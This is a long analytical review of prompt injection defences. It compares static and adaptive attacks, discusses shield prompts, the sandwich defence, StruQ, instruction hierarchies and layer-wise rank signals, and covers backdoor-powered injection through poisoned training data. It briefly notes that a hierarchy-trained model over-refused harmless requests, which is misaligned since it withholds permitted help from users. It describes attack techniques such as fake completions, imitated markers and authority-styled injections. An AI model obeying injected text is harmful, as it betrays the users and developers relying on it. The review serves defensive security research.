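How well a defence scores depends heavily on the attacks used to test it. In their June paper, He and colleagues tried static and adaptive attacks on seven defences, most of which change prompts or filter text instead of training the model. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful static attack against each defence had an average success rate of 21.7%, compared with 41.8% for the most successful adaptive attack. On a small Llama model, the gap was narrower, at 11.5 percentage points.

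Some of that gap comes from the choice of cases. The researchers ran the static attacks on 420 cases but ran the adaptive ones, which take far more resources, on 40 cases that they already knew to be vulnerable. The results support the general point that static tests make a defence look stronger than it is, but they overstate how much an attacker gains by adapting.

The hardest published test of current models comes from Google DeepMind. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, in eight teams of two. The agents shared notes and could see one another's best attempts. Between them they could query the defending model up to 320 times in each of 100 scenarios. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the defending models resisted in the following shares of scenarios:

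| Defending model | Resisted 150 queries | Resisted all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Attacks succeeded against even the most resistant model in about a third of the scenarios. Increasing the number of queries from 150 to 320 raised the number of scenarios with a successful attack from 13 to 34, so the attackers had not yet run out of ideas.

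The attacker's ability mattered as much as its persistence. Weaker Gemini models almost never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. Attackers can also learn from successful attacks, just as defenders do. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash without saved techniques, Flash resisted 150 queries in 35% of scenarios. When the attacker could save its successes and draw on them in later scenarios, that figure dropped to 5%.

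These numbers may overstate how often real attacks would succeed. Kurakin and colleagues at Google switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini. They also gave the attacker harmless goals, such as getting an agent with a tutoring task to record a health measurement. They did this to test whether the model would follow instructions in a document at all, since it might refuse a harmful instruction simply because it recognises the harm. Real attackers usually want something harmful, so they may succeed less often. However, the researchers argue that an attacker could sometimes combine several harmless steps to produce a harmful result.

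The newest models do far better against attacks written by people. Kurakin and colleagues cite Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, in which attacks carried over from a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. A model that looks almost immune in one test can therefore fail in a third of the scenarios in another.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 also did well against adaptive attackers. Damianakis and Psounis tested three on 97 scenarios and a fourth on 57 of the same scenarios, and none broke more than six. A prewritten attack had already broken four, so adapting helped very little. But these attackers used much weaker models than Gemini 4 Argon, so the result doesn't show whether Claude Haiku 5.5 would withstand the swarm. The OpenAI figures above are for GPT-5.6, which is older than the company's GPT-6 models.

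The companies seem to agree that fixed tests have limits. Damianakis and Psounis quote Anthropic's warning, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, that sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security".

### How close this is to patching

Companies often describe this work in the language of software security. Google says it looks for new attacks on Gemini, catalogues them and builds defences before criminals can use the attacks. According to SecurityWeek, adaptive attacks had raised the success rate against Gemini 2.0's defences in 16 of 24 cases. Google responded by fine-tuning Gemini on attacks generated by an automated red team, so that the model would carry out the user's request and ignore the injected one.

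Much of this does follow the routine for repairing a program, and the developer can keep each attack as a regression test.

The main difference is in the repair. The recruiter's developer found the line of code that pasted a stranger's surname into a command, and replaced it. A developer who trains a model on an attack doesn't have to find out why it worked. Training makes small changes to a vast number of internal values, so afterwards nobody can identify the fault that was fixed, and the developer knows only that the attack succeeds less often.

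Once a model has trained on an attack, that attack is a weaker test than it was for the recruiter's website, because the model may only have learned to recognise it. OpenAI was therefore right to keep its strongest attacks and whole areas of work out of training, and results on those deserve more weight than any score on attacks the model trained on.

Unlike a patch that blocks one input, adversarial training can help a model resist attacks it wasn't trained on. GPT-5.6 resisted at least half of the attacks in each held-out test, although it had trained only on weaker attacks or on other kinds of task. This makes adversarial training better than blocking attacks one at a time, even if it offers much weaker protection than parameterised queries do against SQL injection.

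Patching a program and retraining a model can both open new holes. Honeywell's corrections to Multics introduced the flaw that let the testers back in. Damianakis and Psounis report a similar case from Anthropic's system card, in which early versions of a Claude model trained to recognise injections in tool results became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that the user had pasted in. A developer can look for such side effects in a program by checking the code that depends on the changed line. With a model, the developer has to test every route by which outside text might arrive, and repeat the tests after the next round of training.

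## The case that a shared instruction channel breaks the comparison

Neither a shield prompt nor retraining offers the kind of guarantee a parameterised query does. David C argues that this follows from how language models work, and that more testing and patching won't change it.

### A database has two categories and a model has one

David C works at the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ (The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*). David C noticed that many colleagues with web security experience assumed prompt injection was much like SQL injection. David C's post calls that comparison dangerous because a developer who believes it may expect to find an equivalent of the parameterised query, and design a product as if one existed.

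The argument starts with databases, where an instruction is something the database does and data is something it stores or uses in a query. A parameterised query works because it enforces this existing distinction. David C makes the same point about a feature of Arm processors that tags each piece of memory with its purpose and enforces the separation.

A language model has only one operation. It takes the tokens so far, x₁ to xₙ, and calculates how likely each possible next token is:

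p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

A language model calculates probabilities for the next token from all the text so far. The program adds a token to the end and runs the calculation again. In the recruiter's system, that text includes both the instruction to score the CV and the CV itself, and the model has no separate step for checking who wrote which part.

Researchers have tried to detect injections, to train models to prioritize instructions over data, and to mark the data so that it stands out. In a post, David C argues that all three approaches try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one, and concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

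This is a good argument against expecting a guarantee, but it doesn't prove that models must remain easy to fool. A database also receives its commands and data as strings of numbers, but programmers wrote the rules for handling them, and other people can read and check those rules. A model's rule, if it has one, is spread over billions of values learned in training. It might still be very reliable, since the tokens include the marks that show where the CV begins. However, nobody can yet inspect the rule and show that it holds for every possible CV. David C says only that there is "a good chance" of never having a proper fix.

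### The confused deputy

David C suggests treating prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem instead. The name comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler recorded statistics in its home folder, so the company gave it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging notes. One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler wrote the notes over the billing records.

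The compiler had the company's permission to write in the folder and the user's permission to write to the user's own files, but it could not indicate to the operating system which permission it was using. Checking for the billing file's name would not have solved the problem, because the folder held other sensitive files.

Hardy's solution was the *capability*, which works like a key that both identifies a file and gives the holder the right to use it. Users would hand the compiler a key instead of typing a file name. A user with no key to the billing file could not hand one over, and the compiler would not need to use its own.

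An email assistant can be a confused deputy too. Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023) gives the example of an email that tells the assistant to delete all its owner's messages. The stranger who sent it has no right to delete anything, but the assistant does. The compiler handled its two jobs in different parts of its code, so a programmer could attach the right permission to each. But the assistant decides whether to delete in a single calculation over the owner's request and the stranger's email, and the output doesn't record which of them caused the decision.

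This is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The classic flaw can be fixed, but David C thinks prompt injection can only be managed, mainly by limiting what a misled model can do. A system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

### Willison's posts of 2022 and 2023

Willison was more hopeful in the post that named prompt injection, and wanted OpenAI to let programmers send the instruction and the data as separate parameters, as in a parameterised query. Niel Thiart pointed out that one GPT-3 model already accepted them separately but was still vulnerable to attacks in the data.

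Four days later, Willison (2022), in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, quoted a programmer known as glyph on why the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for prompt injection. SQL injection comes from a syntax error and can be fixed by correcting the syntax, but a prompt has no formal syntax to correct. Willison added that no number of automated tests could rule out an attack worded in a way the developer hadn't predicted, and that developers would have to start again with each new version of the model.

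OpenAI later gave GPT-4 a "system prompt", a separate place for the developer's instructions. In *Prompt injection* (April 2023), Willison described getting past it with a user message that imitated the format of a system prompt. The same week, he added a note to his original post saying that separate parameters looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with existing models.

In May 2023, Willison criticised a training course, made in partnership with OpenAI, that advised developers to put delimiters around untrusted text. *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection* (Willison, 2023) explains that the delimiters, the instruction and the data all become one list of integers. Willison got past the delimiters without using any himself, by making the task look finished and then setting another. Chen and colleagues cite this as a source of the fake completion attack, so one of their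 defences derives from a demonstration that marking the data doesn't work.

Willison calls adding pleas and warnings to a prompt "prompt begging". In *Prompt injection explained, with video, slides, and a transcript*, Willison (2023) says this leads to a battle of wills between the developer and the attacker. He considers stopping 99% of attacks a failing grade in security, because attackers will keep trying until they find the 1% that work.

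He tried these attacks by hand on models that are now very old, so their success is weak evidence about current models. His explanation of why they worked remains more relevant.

### Why a shield prompt has influence but no authority

The same argument applies to shield prompts. When a developer uses one, the probability of a response O is

p(O | I + D + P + S + I)

The attacker chooses the injected text P, and the developer chooses the shield text S. Both affect the model's response in the same way, as text that influences what comes next. S can make the attacker's preferred response much less likely, but nothing guarantees that it will outweigh P. In a parameterised query, by contrast, the database treats the attacker's input only as data, so the input can't change the command.

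Chen and colleagues explain that the ignore shield cancels the user's instruction along with the attacker's, so the developer has to repeat the user's. The developer lacks the authority over the model that would let them cancel only the attacker's instruction.

A defence that influences the model without having authority over it can still stop the attacks it is tested against, though whether it will stop later ones depends on what attackers and defenders can each do. On GPT-4o, the combined attack succeeded in 79 of 208 direct cases against the sandwich defence and in none against the ignore shield. Chen and colleagues found that their shields worked better on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5. This weakens the earlier suggestion that attack wording mainly helps small models, although GPT-4o is now an old model.

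### What each side controls

| | Developer | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Last position | Can always write after the document | Can write last only within the document |
| Reserved markers | Can use them if the model's owner allows it | Can only imitate them, if the program filters properly |
| Original instruction | Has the exact text | May know it or have to guess |
| Order of moves | Has to choose a defence first | Can study the defence before attacking |
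| Number of tries | Uses one defence for many attackers | Can try again, and may be able to rehearse |

The last position in the prompt is probably the developer's best advantage, because the attacker can't take it away. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024; a different Chen from the one who proposed shield prompts) tested a warning placed before the data and a reminder of the task placed after it, both on a small Llama model. The attack succeeded in 96% of cases with no defence, 83% with the warning and 39% with the reminder. The wording differed too, so position may not explain the whole gap.

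Reserved markers offer less protection than they seem to. Application providers usually filter them out of untrusted text because they can make attacks very effective. When Chen and colleagues let the attacker use the real conversation template, at least 98% of attacks succeeded with no defence and 2% to 17% succeeded against the template shield. But a model may also accept an imitation. Chen, Piet and colleagues tried slightly altered markers on two undefended models whose own markers were ordinary text, and these worked in 61% to 93% of cases, not far below the real ones. A company that builds on another firm's model also may not control the markers. Chen and colleagues could not change the template on OpenAI's models, so they tested only the ignore and fake completion shields on those models.

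How much the attacker knows about the original instruction depends on the product. A stranger who emails an assistant can't know what its owner will ask tomorrow, but a job applicant can make a good guess, because the recruiter gives every CV the same instruction. Willison advises developers to treat their prompts as public, since people can usually get a model to reveal them, and Chen, Piet and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the prompt. This knowledge probably helps the attacker. When Chen, Piet and colleagues had a language model write attacks on their own defence, 68% of the attacks were closely related in meaning to the original instruction.

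The attacks written by a language model took about 100 queries each, while the gradient-based search took about 256,000, all on the attacker's own copy of the model. On a live product, failed attempts leave traces. David C expects that attackers will usually have to refine their attempts, and advises developers to watch for failed tool calls, which may reveal an attack early. Chen, Piet and colleagues suggest limiting the rate of queries and banning people who keep probing.

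### Building a partial separation

Chen, Piet and colleagues published *StruQ* almost two years before David C's post and drew nearly the opposite lesson from the history of injection attacks. One of their examples is the old telephone network, which sent its control signals over the same line as callers' voices, so a caller could make free calls by playing a particular tone into the handset. Telephone companies eventually stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel. *StruQ* describes prompt injection as the same fault and proposes the same solution, a model that takes the instruction and the data as two inputs.

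The first of StruQ's two parts is an ordinary program that puts the instruction and the data in separate sections, divided by reserved markers. It deletes any text in the data that would become a marker, and repeats this until none is left, because deleting one marker can join the halves of another.

The second part is training. The researchers start with a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions. They leave half the training examples unchanged. In the other half, they add an extra instruction to any data an example includes, sometimes after a made-up reply, and the correct response answers only the instruction in the proper section. The extra instructions come from the same collection as the genuine ones, so the model can't learn to reject them by subject or tone and has to learn from where they appear.

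Only the first part of StruQ is a real separation of the kind David C has in mind, because it uses ordinary code to prevent the attacker from writing a marker. The second part relies on the model learning what the markers mean. The results fit this division. On two models with 7 billion parameters, attacks written by hand, including those with altered markers, succeeded at most 2% of the time. Attacks written by a language model succeeded 9% of the time on one model and 36% on the other, and the gradient-based search succeeded 58% and 56% of the time. Without StruQ, the last two kinds of attack had succeeded at least 97% of the time.

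StruQ also suits only programs that send instructions and data separately. Chen, Piet and colleagues doubt that people chatting with a model would want to mark which parts of their messages were instructions.

OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the sources of text instead of dividing them into two groups. The developer's system message ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then the output of tools. A lower source may add to a higher one but not contradict it. For example, if the developer has set up a chatbot to sell cars, a user may have it speak Spanish but not sell a car for a dollar.

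To teach the first half of this rule, the researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. For the second half, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting instruction. They treated every instruction in a web page as conflicting, and used another model to write injections for the training examples.

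After training, GPT-3.5 Turbo became more resistant in all of Wallace and colleagues' main tests, by up to 63%. It also got better at resisting injections from tools other than web browsing, even though the training had left those tools out. Training worked much better than explaining the ranking of instructions in the system message, which suggests that a model needs to learn a boundary through training. However, in two tests that used harmless requests designed to look like attacks, the trained model refused more often. Wallace and colleagues thought it was probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. They were right to be cautious, given how often PIPETTE's researchers later hijacked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with this kind of training.

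Researchers are still extending the idea. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a hierarchy with five levels. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that if a program mistakenly gives untrusted text a high rank, a model trained this way will give that text more influence.

In both StruQ and the instruction hierarchy, the markers enter the model only at the start of the calculation. A model processes its input in a series of layers, and Kariyappa and Suh suspected that the signal fades along the way. They therefore add the rank of each token again at every layer. If xᵢⱼ is the list of numbers that represents token i at layer j, and kᵢ is the token's rank, the layer works with

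x′ᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ + sⱼ(kᵢ)

where sⱼ(kᵢ) is a list of numbers that the model learns for that rank at that layer. The developer's program assigns the rank, so the attacker's wording can't change it. On an 8-billion-parameter model, this adds only about 0.005% to the number of parameters.

Kariyappa and Suh compared three ways of supplying the rank, using the same training for each. Simple prewritten attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against all three. The table shows how often a gradient-based attack succeeded after supervised fine-tuning.

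| Model | Markers between sections | Rank added to each token at the start | Rank added at every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 19.9% | 11.3% |

Kariyappa and Suh also tried a different training method, which shows the model a good and a bad response to each attack. Adding the rank at every layer again gave the lowest attack success rates, at 5.2%, 1.6% and 2.8% for the three models in the same order. These impressive improvements count against any claim that separation inside a model is impossible. But the searches behind the table ran for only 50 steps, compared with 500 in the StruQ tests, and a longer search might succeed more often. Kariyappa and Suh tested single exchanges, not agents, and offer no formal guarantee.

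### Whether models follow the label or the style

A model that ignores an injection may have recognised that the text came from a document, or it may only have recognised a familiar kind of attack. A success rate doesn't show which of these happened, even though the first ability should also work against new attacks and the second may not.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal values. They took passages of ordinary web text and labelled each one in turn as the user's words, a tool's output, the model's own reasoning and so on. They then trained a *probe*, a simple program that estimates a token's label from the model's internal values. Because the passages were the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the labels.

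The researchers next gave the probe real conversations in which they had relabelled the user's messages as tool output. If the models relied on the label, the probe should have classified this text as tool output. On four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, it assigned an average probability of 76% to 88% to the text being the user's and at most 20% to its being tool output. The models seemed to identify the source of text mostly by its style.

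This misreading also predicted whether attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts to hijack an agent, the injected command was the same but the text around it varied. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the probe scored the command as least likely to be the user's, and 70% of the time when it scored it as most likely. In a separate test on jailbreaks that imitated a trusted source, removing the imitation but keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. That is fairly strong evidence that style helps cause the failure.

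Ye and colleagues conclude that current defences work by memorising attacks, and that the boundary between sources "does not exist" in the models' internal representations. The claim about the boundary is slightly too strong, since changing the label moved the probe's readings somewhat. Their conclusion about current defences also goes beyond the four models they probed. They mention StruQ and the method of Kariyappa and Suh as attempts to make the source clearer, but did not probe models trained with either method. Probing those models would show whether they have learned to follow the label or have only become better at spotting attacks.

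The difference also matters in ordinary use. A model that has learned only to distrust a certain style has to distrust it everywhere. If it learns to distrust requests to upload files, for example, it may also hesitate or refuse when its owner asks it to upload one.

Role confusion may also explain why shield prompts work, which Chen and colleagues leave open. A made-up reply sounds like the model's own turn, and the instruction after it sounds like the user's, so a model that identifies speakers by style may accept both as real even without the proper markers. If so, training a model to rely on the markers instead would weaken the fake completion shield along with the attacks it copies.

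## Do reused attack prompts survive an attacker who knows about them?

A shield prompt can be useful without any authority over the model, as long as it keeps working once attackers know about it. Attackers can easily find out, because Chen and colleagues published the wording and the code. The best evidence on what a determined attacker can do comes from tests of the most similar defence, the sandwich defence.

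### Why security assumes that the attacker knows

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued in an essay that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The only secret should be the key, which an army can change whenever it likes. Thousands of soldiers can't keep a design secret for years, and replacing a design after a leak is slow and expensive. Engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to much more than ciphers.

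Nasr and colleagues follow it in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that a test measures the strength of the defence and not the limits of one attacker. They accept a defence that is safe only because breaking it would take more computing than anybody has, but not one that a cluster of ordinary processors could break in a day.

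A shield prompt has no key, because the wording is the whole defence. A company could write its own wording and keep it private, but attackers don't need to read it if they can keep trying and see which attempts get through.

In one experiment, keeping a defence secret made attacks less successful, but a persistent attacker still usually got through. MELON, a defence for agents, runs the model a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's. If the model makes the same tool call both times, MELON treats the call as the result of an injection. This works best if the attacker doesn't know about the second run. On Llama-3.3-70B, attackers using an automated search succeeded in 76% of cases when they knew nothing about MELON and in 95% when they had full knowledge of it.

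### What happened to the sandwich defence

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published a study of attacks on twelve defences. The defences include prompts, training methods, separate filters and secret checks like MELON's. The study used four kinds of attacker: programs that use a model's gradients, programs that learn by reinforcement, programs that search by rewriting earlier attempts, and people. For each defence, the researchers chose the attackers that seemed most likely to break it. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of the twelve defences had success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

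They tested the sandwich with agents on 80 AgentDojo cases and allowed the search up to 800 attempts per case. The table compares the search with a single prewritten attack.

| Model | Prewritten attack, no defence | Prewritten attack, sandwich | Search, no defence | Search, sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 21% | 100% | 95% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 69% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35% | 25% | 100% | 100% |
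| MetaSecAlign-70B | 5% | 4% | 96% | 99% |

The paper's main text summarises these results together with those for spotlighting, a defence that marks which text to trust. For both defences, it gives success rates "as low as 1%" for static attacks and above 95% for adaptive ones. But the detailed figures show that the 1% is for spotlighting, and that the search broke the sandwich defence in only 69% of cases on GPT-5 Mini.

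Adding the sandwich stopped the search in four or five more cases out of 80 on two of the models and in no additional cases on the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It didn't slow the attacker down much either. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 14 attempts with the sandwich and 13 without.

Nasr and colleagues explain that repeating the user's task only emphasises it, which does little against an injection that presents the attacker's goal as part of that task.

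An online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes also produced 178 working attacks on the sandwich defense. That count is hard to interpret because the contest paid extra for short attacks, which encouraged people to resubmit trimmed versions of the same idea. The success rates are more informative. On the one task that tested the defense, between 0.2% and 12% of submissions worked, depending on the model. Compared with the same task without the defense, the rate was higher for three of the six model settings, lower for two and unchanged for one.

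Nobody had told the contestants that a defence might be present, and they could only watch what the agent did and try again. The sandwich defence therefore failed against people who hadn't studied it, which is worse for its users than if it had failed against experts in how it works.

These attackers had advantages that a real one may lack. They could follow the agent's tool calls as it worked, and an attack counted as a success even if the agent never finished the user's task. Nasr and colleagues also say that they weren't trying to measure how hard each defence is to break. Still, breaking the sandwich defence typically took 14 attempts, which suggests that it wasn't very hard.

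### The trained defences, and attacks that fail

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to resist injections. Attacks on it had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and the search raised this to 96%. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded against StruQ in every case the researchers tried.

*Learning to Inject* (2026) describes an automated attacker that had much less success against MetaSecAlign, beating the 70B model only 21.88% of the time. Someone who saw only that figure might think the model was fairly safe.

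The *RAISED* researchers tried to attack their own defended models with PISmith, but in most configurations the attacker never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. They left this out of their results rather than report a success rate near zero, because a failed search "is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

Training can do better than MetaSecAlign did. Nasr and colleagues think it has to include attacks developed during training, as OpenAI later did with GPT‑Red. Google's swarm of agents failed to break Gemini 4 Argon in about two-thirds of scenarios. The sandwich defense has no comparable recent success against an attacker trying to beat it.

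### An old lesson

Researchers had good reason to expect all this, because for about a decade they had watched new defences for image-recognition systems fail against slightly modified versions of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues complain that later tests of language models were less demanding, since researchers often reused a fixed list of attacks or ran a general-purpose attack without adjusting it to the defence.

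*Automatic and Universal Prompt Injection Attacks against Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) also gave a direct warning about the sandwich defence. It used gradients to optimise attacks on Llama 2 across seven ordinary tasks, such as summarising text and detecting spam. Three kinds of handwritten attack never succeeded, so a test with only those would have given the model a perfect score. The optimised attacks succeeded 81% of the time when the attacker wanted one fixed response whatever the user asked.

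Liu and colleagues then added five defences, including the sandwich. Attacks optimised without the defences lost about a third of their effectiveness on average. When the researchers optimised the attacks with the defences in place, they recovered to 85% of their original effectiveness. The model is now very old. The 85% is also an average over the five defences, so it doesn't show exactly how the sandwich did. But the paper appeared in March 2024, eight months before the paper on shield prompts.

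Later work supports this conclusion. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that developers had generally designed defences like spotlighting around fixed sets of handwritten attacks. He et al. found that adaptive attacks did better than static ones against every type of defence they tested. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually broke.

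### How far the result carries over to shield prompts

None of these studies tested the four shields. No adaptive test of them has turned up elsewhere, though one may exist. The closest is Chen and colleagues' own experiment with two gradient-based attacks, but they may have run the attack searches without the shields in place. In that experiment, the escape shield did almost exactly as well as the sandwich defense, and the other three shields did better.

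One reason to expect shields to fail is that, like the sandwich defense, they rely on putting the user's instruction last.

The explanation for the sandwich's failure also seems to apply to shields. An ignore shield tells the model to disregard earlier instructions, but the model still has to use the document. The shield may therefore not cover an injection that looks like information about the user's task. A made-up reply has a similar weakness, because it implies that the previous task is finished but not that anything in the document was false.

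RPO, one of the twelve defences, resembles a shield prompt in another way: it protects a model with defensive text derived from attacks. A program finds this text by gradient search and tunes it against existing attacks. Two kinds of adaptive attacker beat RPO 98% and 96% of the time. However, RPO differs from a shield prompt in that it is meant for jailbreaks, where the model should refuse, and its text does not come from an attacker's phrases.

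There are also decent reasons not to apply the result to the shields. Against static attacks, they sometimes did far better than the sandwich, as the ignore shield did on GPT-4o. A difference that large suggests that the extra words do something that repetition doesn't. They might at least make the attacker work harder, even if they don't stop the attack.

The tasks also differed: Nasr and colleagues attacked agents, which give an attacker many openings, whereas Chen and colleagues tested only written answers. A shield might withstand attacks in that narrower setting, just as the sandwich defense might do better there than it did with agents.

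The template shield has the best chance of being an exception, since it uses the model's own markers. But the markers may not be enough, because Ye and colleagues found that models rely more on a text's style than on its label.

Given this evidence, neither the ignore shield nor the escape shield is likely to hold up much better than the sandwich against a persistent attacker. The template shield is harder to predict. The evidence doesn't justify reporting the sandwich's 95% as a measured result for any of these shields.

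### Long documents

A prewritten attack can sometimes work as well as one found by search. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested injections in documents of thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. In one of its four tasks, the model acts as a recruiter and decides from a CV whether the candidate is qualified. In the others, it reviews research papers, reviews code changes or summarises email threads.

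The tests of defences used Llama-3.1-8B and a static attack written as if it came from somebody in authority. Each task had 100 artificial documents.

| Task | No defence | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a paper | 100% | 100% |
| Screening a CV | 100% | 96% |
| Summarising email | 97% | 95% |
| Reviewing code | 94% | 92% |

With 100 documents per task, differences this small don't show that the sandwich helped. Without an attack, the model approved only about 7% of the CVs.

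Liu and colleagues blame the length of the documents, but their results for the sandwich defense don't fit that explanation well. In their tests, the defense was nearly as useless on three older benchmarks with much shorter texts. On AgentDojo, for example, the attack succeeded 28% of the time both with and without it.

The paper reports using the same "combined" attack to compare short and long texts, but the long-document averages match the results for the authority attack. Some of the apparent effect of length may therefore come from using a stronger attack. The paper also gives two success rates, 70% and 97%, for what seems to be the same attack on the undefended email task.

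The attacker's goal may matter more than the length. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the injection set a separate task, whereas the dishonest job applicant wants the model to screen the CV, as the recruiter asked, but reach the wrong conclusion. Repeating the recruiter's question does nothing to prevent that. Putting a shield prompt in front of the question may not prevent it either, though this is a guess because *LongPIBench* doesn't include shield prompts.

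The attack also works against larger models. Averaged over the four tasks, it succeeded 61% of the time against GPT-5.6 with no added defence, even though OpenAI had trained that model on GPT‑Red's attacks. Liu and colleagues don't report how GPT-5.6 did with the sandwich defence.

Phan and colleagues obtained much better results for the sandwich in November 2026. They asked Llama-3.1-70B questions about short passages and texts of roughly 4,000 words. The attack succeeded against the undefended model 90% of the time on short texts and 99% on long ones. The sandwich cut these rates to 16% and 40%. With the sandwich, the model also answered 80% of the questions about short texts correctly, compared with 14% without a defence.

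They designed their adaptive attack to get past MINE, their own filter, which passes on only the parts of a document most relevant to the question. They did not adapt it to the sandwich, so the result shows that the sandwich can stop an attacker who has prepared for a different defence. In the same study, the prewritten *TopicAttack* beat the sandwich far more often than the attack designed for MINE did, succeeding 80% of the time on short texts and 69% on long ones.

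Phan and colleagues' results also count against length as a general explanation. On the 70B model, five static attacks succeeded against the sandwich an average of 29% of the time with short texts and 25% with long ones. Their model was much larger than the one in *LongPIBench*, and their injections mostly set unrelated tasks, such as writing an advertisement. Either difference could explain why the sandwich did so much better in their tests.

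### When the attacker can reach the training data

Several of the people who proposed shield prompts later studied a more powerful attacker. In *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) assume the attacker can slip examples into the data used to train a model. These examples create a backdoor, which makes the model obey any instruction that comes with a secret trigger. The model behaves normally until the trigger appears, so its owner may not notice anything wrong.

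The researchers altered 2% of 100,000 training examples. In tests with phishing, advertising and simple questions, injections containing the trigger then succeeded against the sandwich defense 97.5% to 100% of the time. Most of the attacks still worked after further training with StruQ.

This test was especially hard for the sandwich defence because the model had in effect learned to ignore it. The altered examples repeated the user's instruction after the injected one, but still treated the answer to the injected instruction as correct.

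An attacker who only sends an email or a CV can't do this. The attack also weakened when the researchers altered fewer examples. With 0.1% altered, or about 100 examples, it succeeded roughly 70% of the time against one model, and StruQ cut that to about 7%. The paper cites the shield prompts but doesn't test them. Its results are a reason to be careful about where training data comes from, but they provide very little evidence about how a shield would do on a model nobody has tampered with.

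### What a cheap defence is worth

Defenders of simple prompts can reply that most attackers aren't running a search with 800 attempts. Nasr and colleagues make a similar point about programs that scan for injections. They broke every one they tested but still think these programs are useful in practice, because the programs are easy to install and block some unskilled or opportunistic attackers.

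Many attackers are like that. For example, some researchers have hidden instructions in white or tiny text in papers they submitted to conferences, hoping that a model would help to review them. Someone who does this usually gets one attempt and little feedback, and may have copied the wording from somebody else, so the attack is much closer to a static test than to the contest.

The sandwich can be quite effective against static attacks. Phan and colleagues tested it with InjecAgent, a set of tests in which a tool's output tries to make an agent misuse another tool. Across five kinds of static attack, it reduced the attacks' success rate on Llama-3.1-70B from 96.5% to 12%. A reduction that large makes one extra line of prompt worth adding, even if an expert could get past it.

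But the line can also make the agent perform worse. In those tests, the share of runs in which the agent followed the required format fell from 98.8% to 77.8%, and the 12% figure counts only the runs that followed it. Nasr and colleagues found no such general decline on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, where the sandwich's effect on the completion rate ranged from a three-point drop to a six-point gain. Developers need to measure the effect on their own product.

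The benefit isn't guaranteed either. The authority attack in *LongPIBench* was written in advance and needed no feedback, yet it beat the sandwich defence almost every time. Skilled attackers also share what they find, as Farmer and Venema saw among intruders in 1993. Others may be able to reuse those attacks on new tasks, since the optimised attacks on Llama 2 worked on instructions that hadn't been used to find them. An unskilled attacker can therefore benefit from an expert's persistence.

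A shield prompt is still reasonable to add if it takes little effort and nothing important depends on it. The danger comes when a company gives its model more power because few static attacks succeeded against it. If the recruiter's shield stops 99% of known attacks, it might save the staff some trouble, but that isn't a good reason to let the model reject and hire people without anyone checking.

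### A test that would settle the matter

The missing experiment wouldn't be especially difficult. Chen and colleagues' code and the AgentDojo tasks are both public. Researchers could run the same cases with no defence, with a plain sandwich, with a sandwich whose reminder has its own user turn (to isolate the effect of the markers), and with each of the four shields.

The attackers would need to work against the finished prompt, with the shield already in it. Letting only some of them read the shield would show how much a company gains by keeping its wording private. The attackers should include people as well as programs, because people broke every scenario they tried in Nasr and colleagues' study, while the automated search broke 69% of the scenarios both tried. Every attacker should first show that they can break the undefended model, so that nobody mistakes an attack that doesn't work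 for a strong defence.

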